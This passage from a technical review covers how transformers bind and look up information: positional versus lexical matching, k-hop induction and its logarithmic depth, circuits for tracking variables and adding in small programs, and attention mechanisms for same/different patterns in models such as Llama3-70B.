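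### Filler and facts lost in the middle

Ordinary text rarely lists 20 clauses in a row, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences with nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. The pattern changed little even when the filler made the text ten times longer. With more filler than that, the lexical mechanism weakened, and answers chosen by position, or near that position, became slightly more common.

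Positional information also became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no usable positional information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The second half was less affected.

The researchers suggest that this combination may help explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use facts from the middle of a long text less reliably than facts near either end. The loss of position in the first half of the list only partly fits this effect, since that half includes groups well before the middle. The test also measured which mechanism determined the answer after an intervention, not how often the model failed to retrieve a fact. The suggestion is plausible, but testing it would require checking whether a stronger lexical signal lets the model retrieve the facts it had missed.

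### What shifts the balance

How much a model relies on each mechanism depends partly on its training data. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the same intervention to lists of up to eight objects. Models trained only on text relied mainly on position, while models also trained on images mostly matched content. According to the paper, positional matching tends to fail on texts longer than those seen in training.

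The way a model encodes position also matters. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, tested 22 models with lists of 20 groups. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was at least 0.59 in the 13 models that use rotary embeddings throughout, and at most 0.53 in the nine that vary their position scheme between layers. The gap between the two sets is small, and the models also differ in size and training data.

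A comparison of three models with 665 million parameters isolates the cause better, because they had the same training settings but different attention layers. The table shows the versions trained on texts of about 16,000 tokens.

| Attention layers | Positional ratio | Accuracy of a probe for place in the list |
|---|---|---|
| all see the whole text, with rotary embeddings | 0.30 | 94.8% |
| half see only 128 tokens, with rotary embeddings in all layers | 0.40 | 91.6% |
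| half see only 128 tokens, with rotary embeddings only in those | 0.14 | 82.7% |

Limiting the range of some layers didn't reduce positional matching, but removing rotary embeddings from the long-range layers did. A probe for the object paired with each box was about 99% accurate in all three models, so the loss was specific to position. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that layers limited to 128 tokens can't number a long list consistently, while the long-range layers lack direct information about position. They haven't tested whether a longer range would restore the numbering. All three models already relied mainly on the lexical mechanism in this task, so removing the embeddings only increased that reliance.

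The third design averaged 58.3 on a set of long-text tasks, against 47.1 for the first design. It also did better when the model had to return the values for several keys, scoring 85.7% against 35.0%. But it was worse at choosing one key from four, scoring 88.2% against 97.0% when the keys had no words in common, and 57.4% against 84.6% when they shared two of their four words.

These results fit a greater reliance on content, because keys that share words partly match the same query. But Enouen and Galhotra didn't intervene on the mechanisms during these tasks, so the change in position scheme may have affected the scores in other ways.

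## Variables in programs and chains of lookups

A question about where Ben lives takes one lookup, because the text gives the answer next to his name. Finding the value of a variable in a program often takes several. Suppose a program contains the lines a = 3, b = a and c = b, and a model has to give the value of c. The line for c leads to b, the line for b leads to a, and only the line for a contains a number. Each step matches a name on the right of one line with the same name on the left of another.

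One attention layer can't perform these steps in sequence. Its heads run in parallel, so no head can look up a name that another head in the same layer is still retrieving. The model needs several layers, or one layer applied repeatedly.

### Repeating the induction step

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study such chains with a task called k-hop induction. If Xᵢ is the token at position i, one hop leads to the position just after the most recent earlier copy of that token:

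find(i) = the largest j ≤ i for which Xⱼ₋₁ = Xᵢ

An ordinary induction head attends to this position. The k-hop task applies find k times, and the answer is the token at the last position reached. If a hop finds no earlier copy, the answer is a special symbol.

Their example is the text baebcabebdea:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
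| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |

The most recent earlier copy of the final a is at position 6, and the token after it is the b at position 7, so one hop gives b. The next hop starts from position 7. The most recent b before that is at position 4, and the token after it is the c at position 5, so two hops give c. The b at position 9 doesn't count because it comes after position 7. A model that searched back from the end of the text would find that b and wrongly output d. A third hop fails because there is no c before position 5.

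### Why the depth can grow logarithmically

The obvious circuit has a previous-token head in the first layer and makes one hop in each later layer, so k hops take k + 1 layers. A model can use far fewer layers if every position processes its own chain at the same time.

After two layers, each position can hold a pointer to the place one hop away, together with the token there. In the example, position 12 points to 7, and position 7 points to 5. In the third layer, each position follows its pointer and copies the pointer it finds, so position 12 now points to 5, two hops away. The other positions have made the same jump, so following the pointers again in the fourth layer covers four hops. The reach doubles with each further layer, so L layers cover 2^(L−2) hops.

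Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for any number of hops k, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each layer needs only one head, and the embedding dimension doesn't have to grow with the length of the text. A chain of 16 hops needs at most 6 layers instead of 17, and a chain of 1,000 hops at most 11 instead of 1,001.

The matching lower bound depends on the "one-versus-two cycle" conjecture, which is unproven but widely used. According to this conjecture, many computers with limited memory that exchange messages in rounds need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2. Sanford and colleagues show that, if the conjecture is true, a model's depth must grow at least in proportion to log k when the embedding dimension times the number of heads grows more slowly than k, and k grows as a power of the text's length, up to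 its square root. The computers can simulate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds, so a model with too few layers would give them a faster method than the conjecture allows. The earlier bound for one-layer models doesn't depend on the conjecture.

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a one-layer attention-only transformer with k heads can't solve the task for k + 1 hops. The proof encodes k + 1 bits in a text so that following the hops reveals whether the number of ones is odd or even, which k heads in one layer can't compute.

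Trained models seem to find the doubling method. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on texts of 100 tokens, using tasks with 0 to 16 hops. Six layers were enough for up to 16 hops, five layers for up to eight, and four layers for up to four. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate pointers in the construction, although that doesn't prove that the models used those pointers in the same way.

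The method depends on processing all positions in parallel. A recurrent network, which reads the text one token at a time, needs either k layers or a width that grows at least in proportion to N/k⁶ for a text of N tokens. A one-layer transformer that writes its intermediate results as text has to write at least k extra tokens unless its size grows at that rate.

### A transformer trained on short programs

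Wu and colleagues asked how a transformer learns to follow such chains in programs. Each of their programs has 16 assignments, followed by a query for the value of one variable. A shortened example is a = 1, b = a, d = 2, e = d, c = b, f = e, with c as the query. The answer is 1, and the lines for d, e and f are distractors. Distractors can also branch off the queried chain, so some mentions of b may be irrelevant to the answer.

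About 30% of the program lines assign a digit, and the rest refer to an earlier variable. The probability that a chain gains another line is proportional to the cube of its length, so a chain of three steps is 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. In early experiments with fewer distractors, models could succeed with shortcuts, such as choosing the value of the longest chain. The final dataset has equal numbers of questions that need one, two, three and four hops.

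The model had 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers with eight heads each. Its training data consisted of 450,000 programs, with no natural language or other code. It learned in three phases.

| Training steps | Accuracy on new programs | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | about 12% | the answer is a digit |
| 1,200–14,000 | a jump to 56% | the answer is often on line 1 or 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | 99%, later above 99.9% | how to follow the chain |

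The first jump began at about step 800 and the second at about step 14,000. Training runs from six random starting points went through the same phases at similar times.

The rules of the second phase work well because line 1 always assigns a digit, and long chains tend to start early in the program. During this phase, accuracy was above 90% when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2. Accuracy on one-hop questions improved more slowly, since their answers could be on any line.

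The model stopped using the line-2 rule as it learned to follow chains, but it kept using the line-1 rule until the end of training. When the answer was on line 1, the model still sent the digit almost directly to the final colon, where it had to answer. Because of this shortcut, accuracy for answers on line 1 dropped sharply when programs had fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, while accuracy for later lines stayed high. The test accuracy of 99.9% did not reveal this weakness because the test programs were as long as those in training.

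### Tracing the value through the program

To find the mechanism that follows chains, Wu and colleagues set aside programs with answers on the first two lines. In the rest, they traced the value with their digit-changing interventions. For b = 8, q = b and z = q, the 8 moves forwards through the program:

- In layers 6 and 7, head 6.5 and to a lesser extent head 7.7 bring it to the b in q = b.
- In layers 7 to 9, heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 carry it along the rest of the chain.
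- By layer 10 it has reached the z in the question.
- In layer 11, heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 move it to the colon.

Head 8.3 takes part in two different hops, so the model doesn't have a separate head for each place in the chain.

To find out how the model matches the names, the researchers tested whether the residual stream at the token on the right of each line also contains the name on the left. They compressed the residual stream vectors with principal component analysis and trained classifiers on the components. With these classifiers, they identified 26 components for the variable's name and ten for a digit. Swapping only these components between programs had the intended effect 87% of the time for names and 92% for digits. In the line b = 8, the residual stream at the token 8 therefore holds both the name b and the value 8, in separate subspaces that the model uses.

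This is largely what iterated induction would need. At the b in q = b, a head can match the current token with the record of b stored beside the 8, and copy the 8. At the q in z = q, another head can match q with the record of q on the previous line. This second hop differs from ordinary induction because the head must copy the 8 that an earlier head brought to that position, rather than the token there, which is b. The record also has to skip the equals sign. The evidence for this reading is the route the value takes and the effect of the swaps. A stronger test would multiply out the heads' query-key matrices to check whether the heads match equal names.

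The model seems to take roughly one hop per layer, unlike the doubling circuit. One exception is four-hop programs, where swapping the activation at a single position stopped working after the second line of the chain. The value may skip some lines, as it would with doubling, or it may travel by several routes, so that changing one has little effect. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

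Wu and colleagues also trained linear probes on the vectors at the end of each line to check whether the model keeps a table of every variable's current value, as an interpreter would. The best probe recovered 31% of the assigned values, and it recovered the complete table only 9% of the time. The model apparently passes values along chains without collecting them in one place, though a linear probe would miss a table stored in a more complicated form.

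### From lookup to arithmetic

A program usually does something with the values it looks up. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small transformer to add two numbers, either of which may be stored in a variable. One of their sequences assigns 47 to b and 6 to f, then asks for b + f, which is 53. Results wrap around at 59, as hours do at 12.

The model has two attention layers of one head each, and a single MLP after the second. Its circuit for b + f works as follows:

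1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so 47 gains a record of b and 6 gains a record of f. The final equals sign attends to the b and f in the question and copies both names.
2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers whose records match those names, and copies 47 and 6.
3. The MLP adds them.

The first step makes the match simpler than in ordinary induction. One head writes the names at both the numbers and the equals sign, so both sides encode them in the same way. In the report's earlier notation, the table of matching scores is

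Eᵀ W′_OVᵀ W_QK W′_OV E

where W′_OV, the OV circuit of the first-layer head, now appears on both sides. The entries for the 12 variables were largest on the diagonal, as an equality match requires.

The same MLP adds numbers whether they came from variables or stood in the question. Just before the MLP, the vector at the equals sign was almost the same for b + f as for 47 + 6. Exoo and colleagues then removed the lookup altogether. They passed every pair of numbers through the second head's OV circuit, added the results and fed the sum to the MLP, which gave the right answer for 99.94% of the pairs. The MLP uses waves, as earlier work on modular addition had found. The input to a neuron for numbers n and m has the form

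cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β)

where k is the frequency of the wave and α and β are fixed shifts. By combining many such neurons, the model can raise the logit of the right sum above the others.

This division of labour explains how the model handles combinations it never saw. The researchers removed about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers from training, in every form, and kept some variables out of one of the two places in the sum. The model still correctly answered 99.4% of questions with new pairs and 99.6% of those with variables in new places. However, it failed to generalise if training covered less than about a quarter of the number pairs, or if sums of two variables were less than about a fifth as common as sums of two plain numbers.

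The model first learned to add, during roughly the first 5,000 steps. The lookup then appeared abruptly, between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the matching scores became concentrated on the diagonal. A last improvement, between steps 14,500 and 16,000, came mainly from one variable, b. The first layer had attended to b too weakly in a place where it never appeared during training. Exoo and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model where the first layer and the MLP already work, one gradient step mainly strengthens the match between equal names. This agrees with what Bietti and colleagues found for induction heads, where a circuit's output has to work before the match can receive a useful gradient.

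The circuit makes two lookups in parallel and does not chain them. It may also work only when the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. The head copies a blend of both values, which is enough for a sum, but for subtraction the model would also have to record which number came first.

### Names in pretrained and weight-sparse models

The inputs to these small models contained only a few letters and numbers. In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) looked for a representation of variable names in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a language model for code. They collected the model's layer 20 vectors at each mention of 26 variables in 1,000 random programs. They then used a classifier to select the 30 dimensions that best predicted the variable's name. In a two-dimensional map of these dimensions, the vectors for each variable formed a separate cluster.

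This is weaker evidence about binding than the subspace in Wu and colleagues' model. Zhao and Du read each vector at the variable's own token, whose embedding already contains the name, and they chose the dimensions because these separated the names. They also didn't test whether changing the subspace changed the answers. The result shows that information about the name is still easy to find in the middle of the model, but it shows little about how the model binds that name to a value.

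Zhao and Du also measured how many directions a head's query-key matrix uses, by dividing the sum of its squared singular values by the largest of them. One head that links variables to their definitions scored 1.19, so a single direction on each side accounts for 84% of the total. A head that handles syntax scored 62. The researchers take the low score as a sign that the first head works as a pointer. But a matrix with only one direction on each side can't compare names. Its score for a query q and a key k would be

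(q · u)(v · k)

with fixed vectors u and v. Every query for which q · u is positive would therefore rank the keys in the same order, whichever variable it named. Such a head could tell definitions from other text, but the choice of the right definition would have to come from the remaining 16% or from other heads.

Removing the eight heads that attended most from variables to their definitions moderately reduced the models' scores at filling in a missing variable name in real code. On Python, Qwen's score fell from 0.890 to 0.853, compared with 0.882 after removing eight random heads. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.335 to 0.265, compared with 0.295 for random heads. These heads help, but without them the models can still fill in most of the names they got right before.

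Zhao and Du give a more general explanation for why binding appears late. The gradient reaching an attention score is proportional to the attention weight at that position. If a head has learned to attend to punctuation, and the punctuation scores 7 higher than the correct variable, the variable gets about 0.1% of the attention and a weak gradient. In a small transformer, binding appeared sooner when the researchers blocked the gradients for syntax tokens or removed those tokens from the programs. Adding noise to the gradients for variables delayed it. All these runs started from the same random weights, so the result needs to be repeated with different ones, but it may explain plateaus like the one in Wu and colleagues' second phase.

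A circuit is easier to read if the model has few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI models trained on Python code with most weights forced to zero. In the sparsest model, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as many parts as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

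One task tests whether a model can track the type of a variable. The program begins with either current = set() or current = "", and later the model must follow "current" with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. Gao and colleagues found a circuit with two heads. A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the position of set() or "". When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 matches it with this copy and fetches the type. The circuit has the same structure as the induction circuit, except that the layer-6 head fetches a type instead of the next word.

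Gao and colleagues are less certain about this circuit than about their simplest one, which closes quotation marks. They inferred the steps by inspecting the circuit, whose channels have 100 connections to the rest of the network. The variable in this version of the task is always named "current", so the circuit never has to choose between names. The layer-4 head sends the name through a single value channel, which carries one number. That number can mark a value as belonging to "current" but would poorly distinguish hundreds of names. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that many of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, unlike those in ordinary models. Testing whether this circuit generalizes would still require programs with several competing variables.

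### Reassignment, scope, longer chains and new names

In most programming languages, a variable can change its value. After x = 1, y = x and x = 2, the value of y is still 1. The circuit that Wu and colleagues found could handle this case because attention reaches only backwards. The x in y = x can copy the 1 but can't attend to the later 2. A circuit that looked up x only at the question, after the whole program, could wrongly retrieve the 2. If two lines before y = x assigned a value to x, both would match equally well, and the head would also need to favour the more recent one. The k-hop task constantly requires this choice because its tokens have many earlier copies. Wu and colleagues' tests vary the length of programs and chains but don't test reassignment separately.

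Scope is a harder problem for matching by name. A variable called x inside a function can be different from an x outside it. To tell them apart, the model would have to add something to the name, such as a tag for the function, and compare both. The programs used by Wu and colleagues and by Exoo and colleagues have no functions, so a circuit could solve either task perfectly and still confuse the two variables.

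The evidence on longer chains is mixed. Wu and colleagues trained their model on chains of at most four hops, but it remained accurate on up to 13 when the answer wasn't on the first two lines. Very long chains are an easier test than they appear. If the programs kept their 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain that starts after line 2 must start on line 3 or 4, so only those two lines could hold the answer. Success at six or eight hops is stronger evidence of a general procedure because more lines could hold the answer.

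Other models have done worse on more hops than they were trained on. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), ordinary transformers with eight, 16 and 24 layers often did better than a four-layer one on the kinds of problem they had trained on, but none extended this to more complex problems. Models that apply the same layers repeatedly could handle more complex problems when they ran more repetitions. Repetition suits this task because every hop is the same operation, but it isn't always enough. *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) trained models on 32-hop induction in texts of 256 tokens. One layer reached 47% accuracy, six separate layers 61%, and one layer applied six times about 66%. Sanford and colleagues' construction needs seven layers for 32 hops, one more than the six layers or six passes used here. Each result also comes from a single training run.

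Theories conflict on whether k-hop induction should be easy for transformers, even when the number of hops, k, is fixed. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares formal descriptions of the tasks that transformers should find easy. One, the star-free languages, includes k-hop induction for every fixed k. Another, a small counting-based programming language called C-RASP, can't express the task when the alphabet has at least k + 3 symbols.

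Wu and colleagues left 10% of the letter-digit pairs out of training, and the model did about as well on them as on the others, so it had not memorised which letter goes with which digit. But all 26 letters appeared in training, as did all 12 variables in Exoo and colleagues' model. Bietti and colleagues found that an induction head can learn to match only the tokens that training required it to match, so success with familiar letters doesn't guarantee success with a new one. Variable names in real programs add a further difficulty because they often consist of several tokens. If a tokeniser splits total_cost and total_count after "total", a head that compares only the first token will match one variable with the other.

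## Recognising patterns of same and different with unseen symbols

The phrases "ball cup ball" and "lamp key lamp" share no words, but in both the third word repeats the first. Psychologists call this pattern ABA and contrast it with ABB, as in "ball cup cup". The circuits described so far use equality to find something else, such as the next token or the value of a variable. Here the model only has to identify which items are the same, because that is the only difference between the two patterns. A model that has learned the pattern, and not just a list of words, should also recognise it in symbols absent from its training data.

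*Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) revisits a dispute that began in 1999, when Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could apply a pattern of same and different to new stimuli, while the neural networks they tested could not. Marcus and colleagues concluded that networks need built-in symbolic operations.

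Geiger and colleagues trace the failures to how the networks' input was encoded. Each symbol, or each property of a symbol, had its own input unit, which was 1 when it was present and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent changes a unit's outgoing weights in proportion to the unit's value. If a symbol never occurs in training, its unit is always 0 and its weights stay at their random starting values, so the network's answer to it is arbitrary.

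The problem disappears if each symbol is a random vector, because every symbol then uses all the units. Geiger and colleagues gave pairs of ten-component vectors to a network with one hidden layer and no attention. In its best configuration, it needed upwards of 1,000 training pairs to judge pairs of entirely new vectors almost perfectly. They also give a solution by hand. For vectors a and b with two components, four hidden units can compute the positive parts of a₁ − b₁, b₁ − a₁, a₂ − b₂ and b₂ − a₂. The sum of these is

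|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|

which is zero only if the vectors are equal. This network tests equality by subtraction, where an attention head would use a product.

A recurrent network also learned the ABA pattern from positive examples alone. After training on all 380 ABA sequences that can be made from 20 symbols, it could complete the pattern with symbols from a new set of 26. A standard output layer never learns to produce a symbol that is missing from the training data, so the researchers had the network predict a vector and took the symbol with the nearest vector as its answer.

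### Template tasks

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, give the problem a general form, which they call a template task. A template is a string in which some places hold wildcards. Putting a different symbol in place of each wildcard produces an example, and every example of a template has the same answer. The templates αα, with the answer +1, and αβ, with the answer −1, define the task of telling same from different. Another pair describes short programs:

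α = 1; β = −1; print(α) → +1

α = 1; β = −1; print(β) → −1

At test time, all the variable names are new, so the model can answer only by finding which of the two names in the assignments matches the one in the print statement.

For any finite set of templates that have no examples in common, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can learn the answers and give them for unseen symbols. With n training examples, the error on a new string is at most

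C √(log(1/δ) / n) + C √(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn), where C and c are constants that depend on the task. The first term comes from noise in the training answers. In the second, ρ measures the diversity of the data. It is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol has of appearing in a template's wildcards. If the examples of αβ draw their two symbols at random from V symbols, each symbol appears in 2/V of them, so ρ is V/2. A vocabulary four times as large therefore halves the second term, while more examples with the same few symbols leave it unchanged.

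The theorem applies to an extremely wide model in which only the last layer is trained and the other weights stay at their random starting values. It shows that even random attention carries the information the task needs, but it doesn't describe the circuit that a fully trained model would learn. In experiments, ordinary transformers needed a very large number of training examples, given how simple the task is, before they answered well on unseen symbols.

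The proof works because such a model answers a new string according to its similarity to each training string. Suppose the training data contain AA, BB and AB, and the model has to judge CC and CD as same or different. An MLP with a separate input unit for each symbol at each position can compare two strings only by counting the positions where their symbols match. Neither CC nor CD shares a symbol with any training string, so the MLP has no basis for treating them differently. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that MLPs trained by standard methods fail on unseen symbols however much data they get.

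A transformer also compares the tokens within each string, because its attention scores are products of pairs of them. If X is a matrix with one row for each token, the product XXᵀ contains all these comparisons. For the two patterns of three items, its rows are as follows:

| Item | Compared with items 1, 2 and 3 in ABA | Compared with items 1, 2 and 3 in ABB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 0 |
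| 2 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 |

Renaming the symbols does not change this table, so a model that reads its answer from these numbers will give the same answer for symbols it has never seen.

### The identity matrix as an equality test

An ordinary head has no direct access to XXᵀ, since its learned QK circuit stands between the two tokens. Boix-Adserà and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix I, with one trainable number a for each head. Leaving out the scaling, the attention score becomes

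xᵢᵀ (W_QK + aI) xⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + a (xᵢ · xⱼ)

If the token vectors have length one and are perpendicular to one another, xᵢ · xⱼ is 1 when the tokens are equal and 0 when they differ. The added term therefore raises the score of every equal pair by a and leaves the other scores unchanged. Because the increase doesn't depend on which token is repeated, the term works as well for a new symbol as for a familiar one.

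An associative memory of the kind Bietti and colleagues describe has the form Σₖ e(k) e(k)ᵀ when it matches tokens directly. The sum includes only the tokens that training has required the head to match. If D isn't among them and the embeddings are perpendicular, then e(D)ᵀ (Σₖ e(k) e(k)ᵀ) e(D) is zero, so without the term aI the head fails to match D with D. Summing over a complete set of perpendicular unit vectors gives the identity matrix, so adding aI has the effect of including every token in the sum. In a real model, embeddings overlap and the residual stream also holds other information, so xᵢ · xⱼ measures similarity more than strict equality.

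On several template tasks, the change reduced the amount of training data needed by about a factor of ten.

A different failure occurs when the answer is an unseen symbol. In the simplest case, the model reads a single token and has to repeat it. It is trained on A, B and C, then tested on D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues analyse a one-layer attention model that uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding. With only one token to attend to, the attention weights are always 1, so learning to copy depends on the OV circuit. Early training adds multiples of e(A) e(A)ᵀ, e(B) e(B)ᵀ and e(C) e(C)ᵀ to this circuit. In a space with many dimensions, e(D) is nearly perpendicular to e(A), e(B) and e(C), so these updates barely help the model copy D. The researchers prove that, as the embedding dimension grows, the initial rate of improvement on unseen symbols goes to zero, even though the model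 keeps improving on the training symbols. The proof covers only the start of training, but models with more dimensions were also worse at copying new symbols in their experiments.

As before, the repair adds a multiple of the identity. Replacing W_OV with W_OV + bI makes each head also write b times the vector it attends to, and the unembedding turns a copy of e(D) into a high logit for D. This second change lets the head output tokens it has never seen, which the ability to match them, provided by a, doesn't guarantee.

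Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with both numbers added to each of its 144 heads, a total of 288 new parameters in a model with 117 million. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. Training on language may produce something similar without these extra parameters. Some heads in the pretrained GPT-2 already had weight matrices with a strong diagonal, and this model learned to tell ABA from ABB better than one that started from random weights. The researchers suggest that the diagonals are the reason, but pretraining also changes many other things.

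### A three-stage circuit in Llama 3

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism in Llama3-70B. Each prompt used randomly chosen words to give two complete examples of a pattern and an incomplete third, such as "ball cup ball, lamp key lamp, tree coin", where the correct next word is "tree". The model was right 95% of the time. Llama had met all these tokens in training, so the task tests whether the model can apply the rule to arbitrary words, not unseen ones.

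They describe three groups of attention heads, which treat A and B as variables:

| Heads | Where they write | What they attend to | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| symbol abstraction heads, in early layers | the third item of each complete example | the equal item earlier in the same example | the variable, A or B |
| symbolic induction heads, in middle layers | the end of the prompt | the third items of the complete examples | the variable that should come next |
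| retrieval heads, in late layers | the end of the prompt | the item of the incomplete example that has this variable | the token itself |

A symbol abstraction head compares words in much the same way as a duplicate-token head. According to Yang and colleagues, the abstraction head's value carries the attended word's position in its example, not the word itself. The duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small also write mainly position. Knowing that the third item equals the first is enough to label it A. The last stage dereferences the variable by looking up A and retrieving "tree".

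To separate the variable from the word, the researchers patched activations between two prompts like these:

- ball cup ball, lamp key lamp, tree coin
- cup ball ball, key lamp lamp, coin tree

Both prompts have the same words as their third items and the same right answer, "tree". But "ball" has the variable A in the first prompt and B in the second. If activations from the second prompt carry only the word, putting them into the first should change nothing. If they carry B, the model's answer should shift towards "coin", which is wrong for both prompts. Patching caused this shift towards "coin" at the third items in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. To test the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped only the last two words. Patching late heads at the end of the prompt then shifted the model's answer towards the other word.

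Removing the heads with the largest effects, in any of the three groups, quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to about zero. When the researchers instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to reduce the probability as much. The patching and the ablations each used only 20 prompts, all with the same layout.

The variables aren't perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts. They found that outputs from the first two groups of heads were similar mainly when the variable was the same, but were also somewhat more similar when the word was the same.

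Symbolic induction heads seem less closely related to ordinary induction heads than their name suggests. Across the model's heads, scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.13. Symbolic induction scores correlated much more strongly, at 0.82, with scores for function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, so symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads seem to be largely the same heads. The attention pattern also doesn't show what the symbolic induction heads match. In these prompts, the next variable is always the one at the third item of each earlier example. A head could find those items from the layout alone and copy their variable, without comparing sequences of variables.

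### How varied the training data must be

Webb, who also co-authored the Llama study, and Li trained smaller models from scratch to find out what makes such a circuit form. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, a transformer the size of GPT-2 small read one complete example and the first two items of another, with tokens drawn at random for every prompt. Three heads in an early layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads, but the other two groups of heads did not appear.

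Instead, the model seemed to apply the rule by rotating representations in the residual stream at the final position. In early layers, the two items of the incomplete example were in separate subspaces, one for each variable. Over the following layers, their representations moved according to the rule, so that the correct item ended up in the subspace used for the output. To test this account, the researchers trained a probe on ABA prompts to recognise when the first of the two items was the right answer. On ABB prompts, the same probe followed the variable perfectly in layers 0–4 and the answer perfectly from layer 7 onward. This shows what information is present at each stage, but the researchers didn't intervene on the rotation.

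Li and Webb intervened on the variable by averaging the residual vectors at the third item over many ABA prompts and over matching ABB prompts, then adding the difference to new prompts. The flip rate is the share of these new prompts on which the model then gives the other rule's answer. When each model first reached 95% accuracy, the flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more.

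Models with small vocabularies could therefore solve the task without the variable that the intervention changes. Li and Webb think these models first used simple token statistics, because the models' flip rates rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off. But a model with a flip rate of zero could still be comparing the items. For example, it could compare them directly from the final position, and a change at the third item along one fixed direction might not affect that.

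A test under changed conditions gives more direct evidence that token variety matters. In one version of the training data, half of the tokens occurred only as A and the other half only as B. Models learned this version at every vocabulary size tested. When the researchers reversed the roles at test time, models with 100 tokens failed, but models with much larger vocabularies still succeeded.

Training on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate with 100 tokens from 5% to 95%, but the ten rules also used patterns of five items instead of three, so the effects of rule count and pattern length are hard to separate. Model size also mattered. With 50 tokens, a model with two layers of two heads had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate, when the 12-layer model, which had reached that accuracy much earlier in training, was still at 0%. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked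 the capacity for the statistical solution. They mainly conclude that data diversity matters and architecture does not, but this applies more to the kind of architecture than to its size.

### Equality without attention

To test the role of architecture, Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for comparing symbols. With a vocabulary of 10,000, the flip rate still reached 100% when queries, keys and values shared one matrix. This is a weak test for equality, because using the same matrix for queries and keys is one of the simplest ways to build a duplicate detector. In a more demanding test, a small MLP computed the attention scores instead of a dot product, and the flip rate was about 90%. An MLP with no attention at all reached 100% in all five runs. It also reached 100% in a task with two entity–attribute pairs, where the intervention changed the binding ID at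 the question. The first entity always goes with the first attribute in that task, so the binding ID may simply be an order index.

These results are consistent with the proof that MLPs fail at template tasks, because the conditions differ in two ways. Li and Webb tested their models on new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary, whereas the proof is about tokens that never occurred in training. Their MLP also used the same embedding table for every position, so a token had the same vector wherever it appeared. In the proof, the MLP receives unrelated input units for C in the first position and C in the second.

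A shared code can be enough even for unseen symbols. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, trained MLPs to judge pairs of random vectors and tested them on new ones. They first built a solution with four hidden units. If s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the components of the two vectors, its output is

|s₁ + s₂| − ρ |s₁ − s₂|

where ρ now stands for a fixed weight, and a positive output means "same". For equal vectors, the second part vanishes and the output is 2|s₁|. For different vectors, the output is negative with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50% for ρ = 1, about 94% for ρ = 10 and over 99% for ρ = 100. The network makes mistakes when two different vectors happen to have nearly equal sums.

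Whether training finds such a solution depends on how much the hidden layer changes. Tong and Pehlevan controlled this by dividing the network's output by a constant and adjusting the learning rate to match. With a large constant, the weights had to move far from their starting values. The hidden units then came to resemble those of the hand-built solution, and the network generalised after seeing few symbols, regardless of how many components the vectors had. With a very small constant, the hidden units' weights stayed close to their random starting values. The network could still learn the task but needed many more symbols, at worst in proportion to the square of the number of components.

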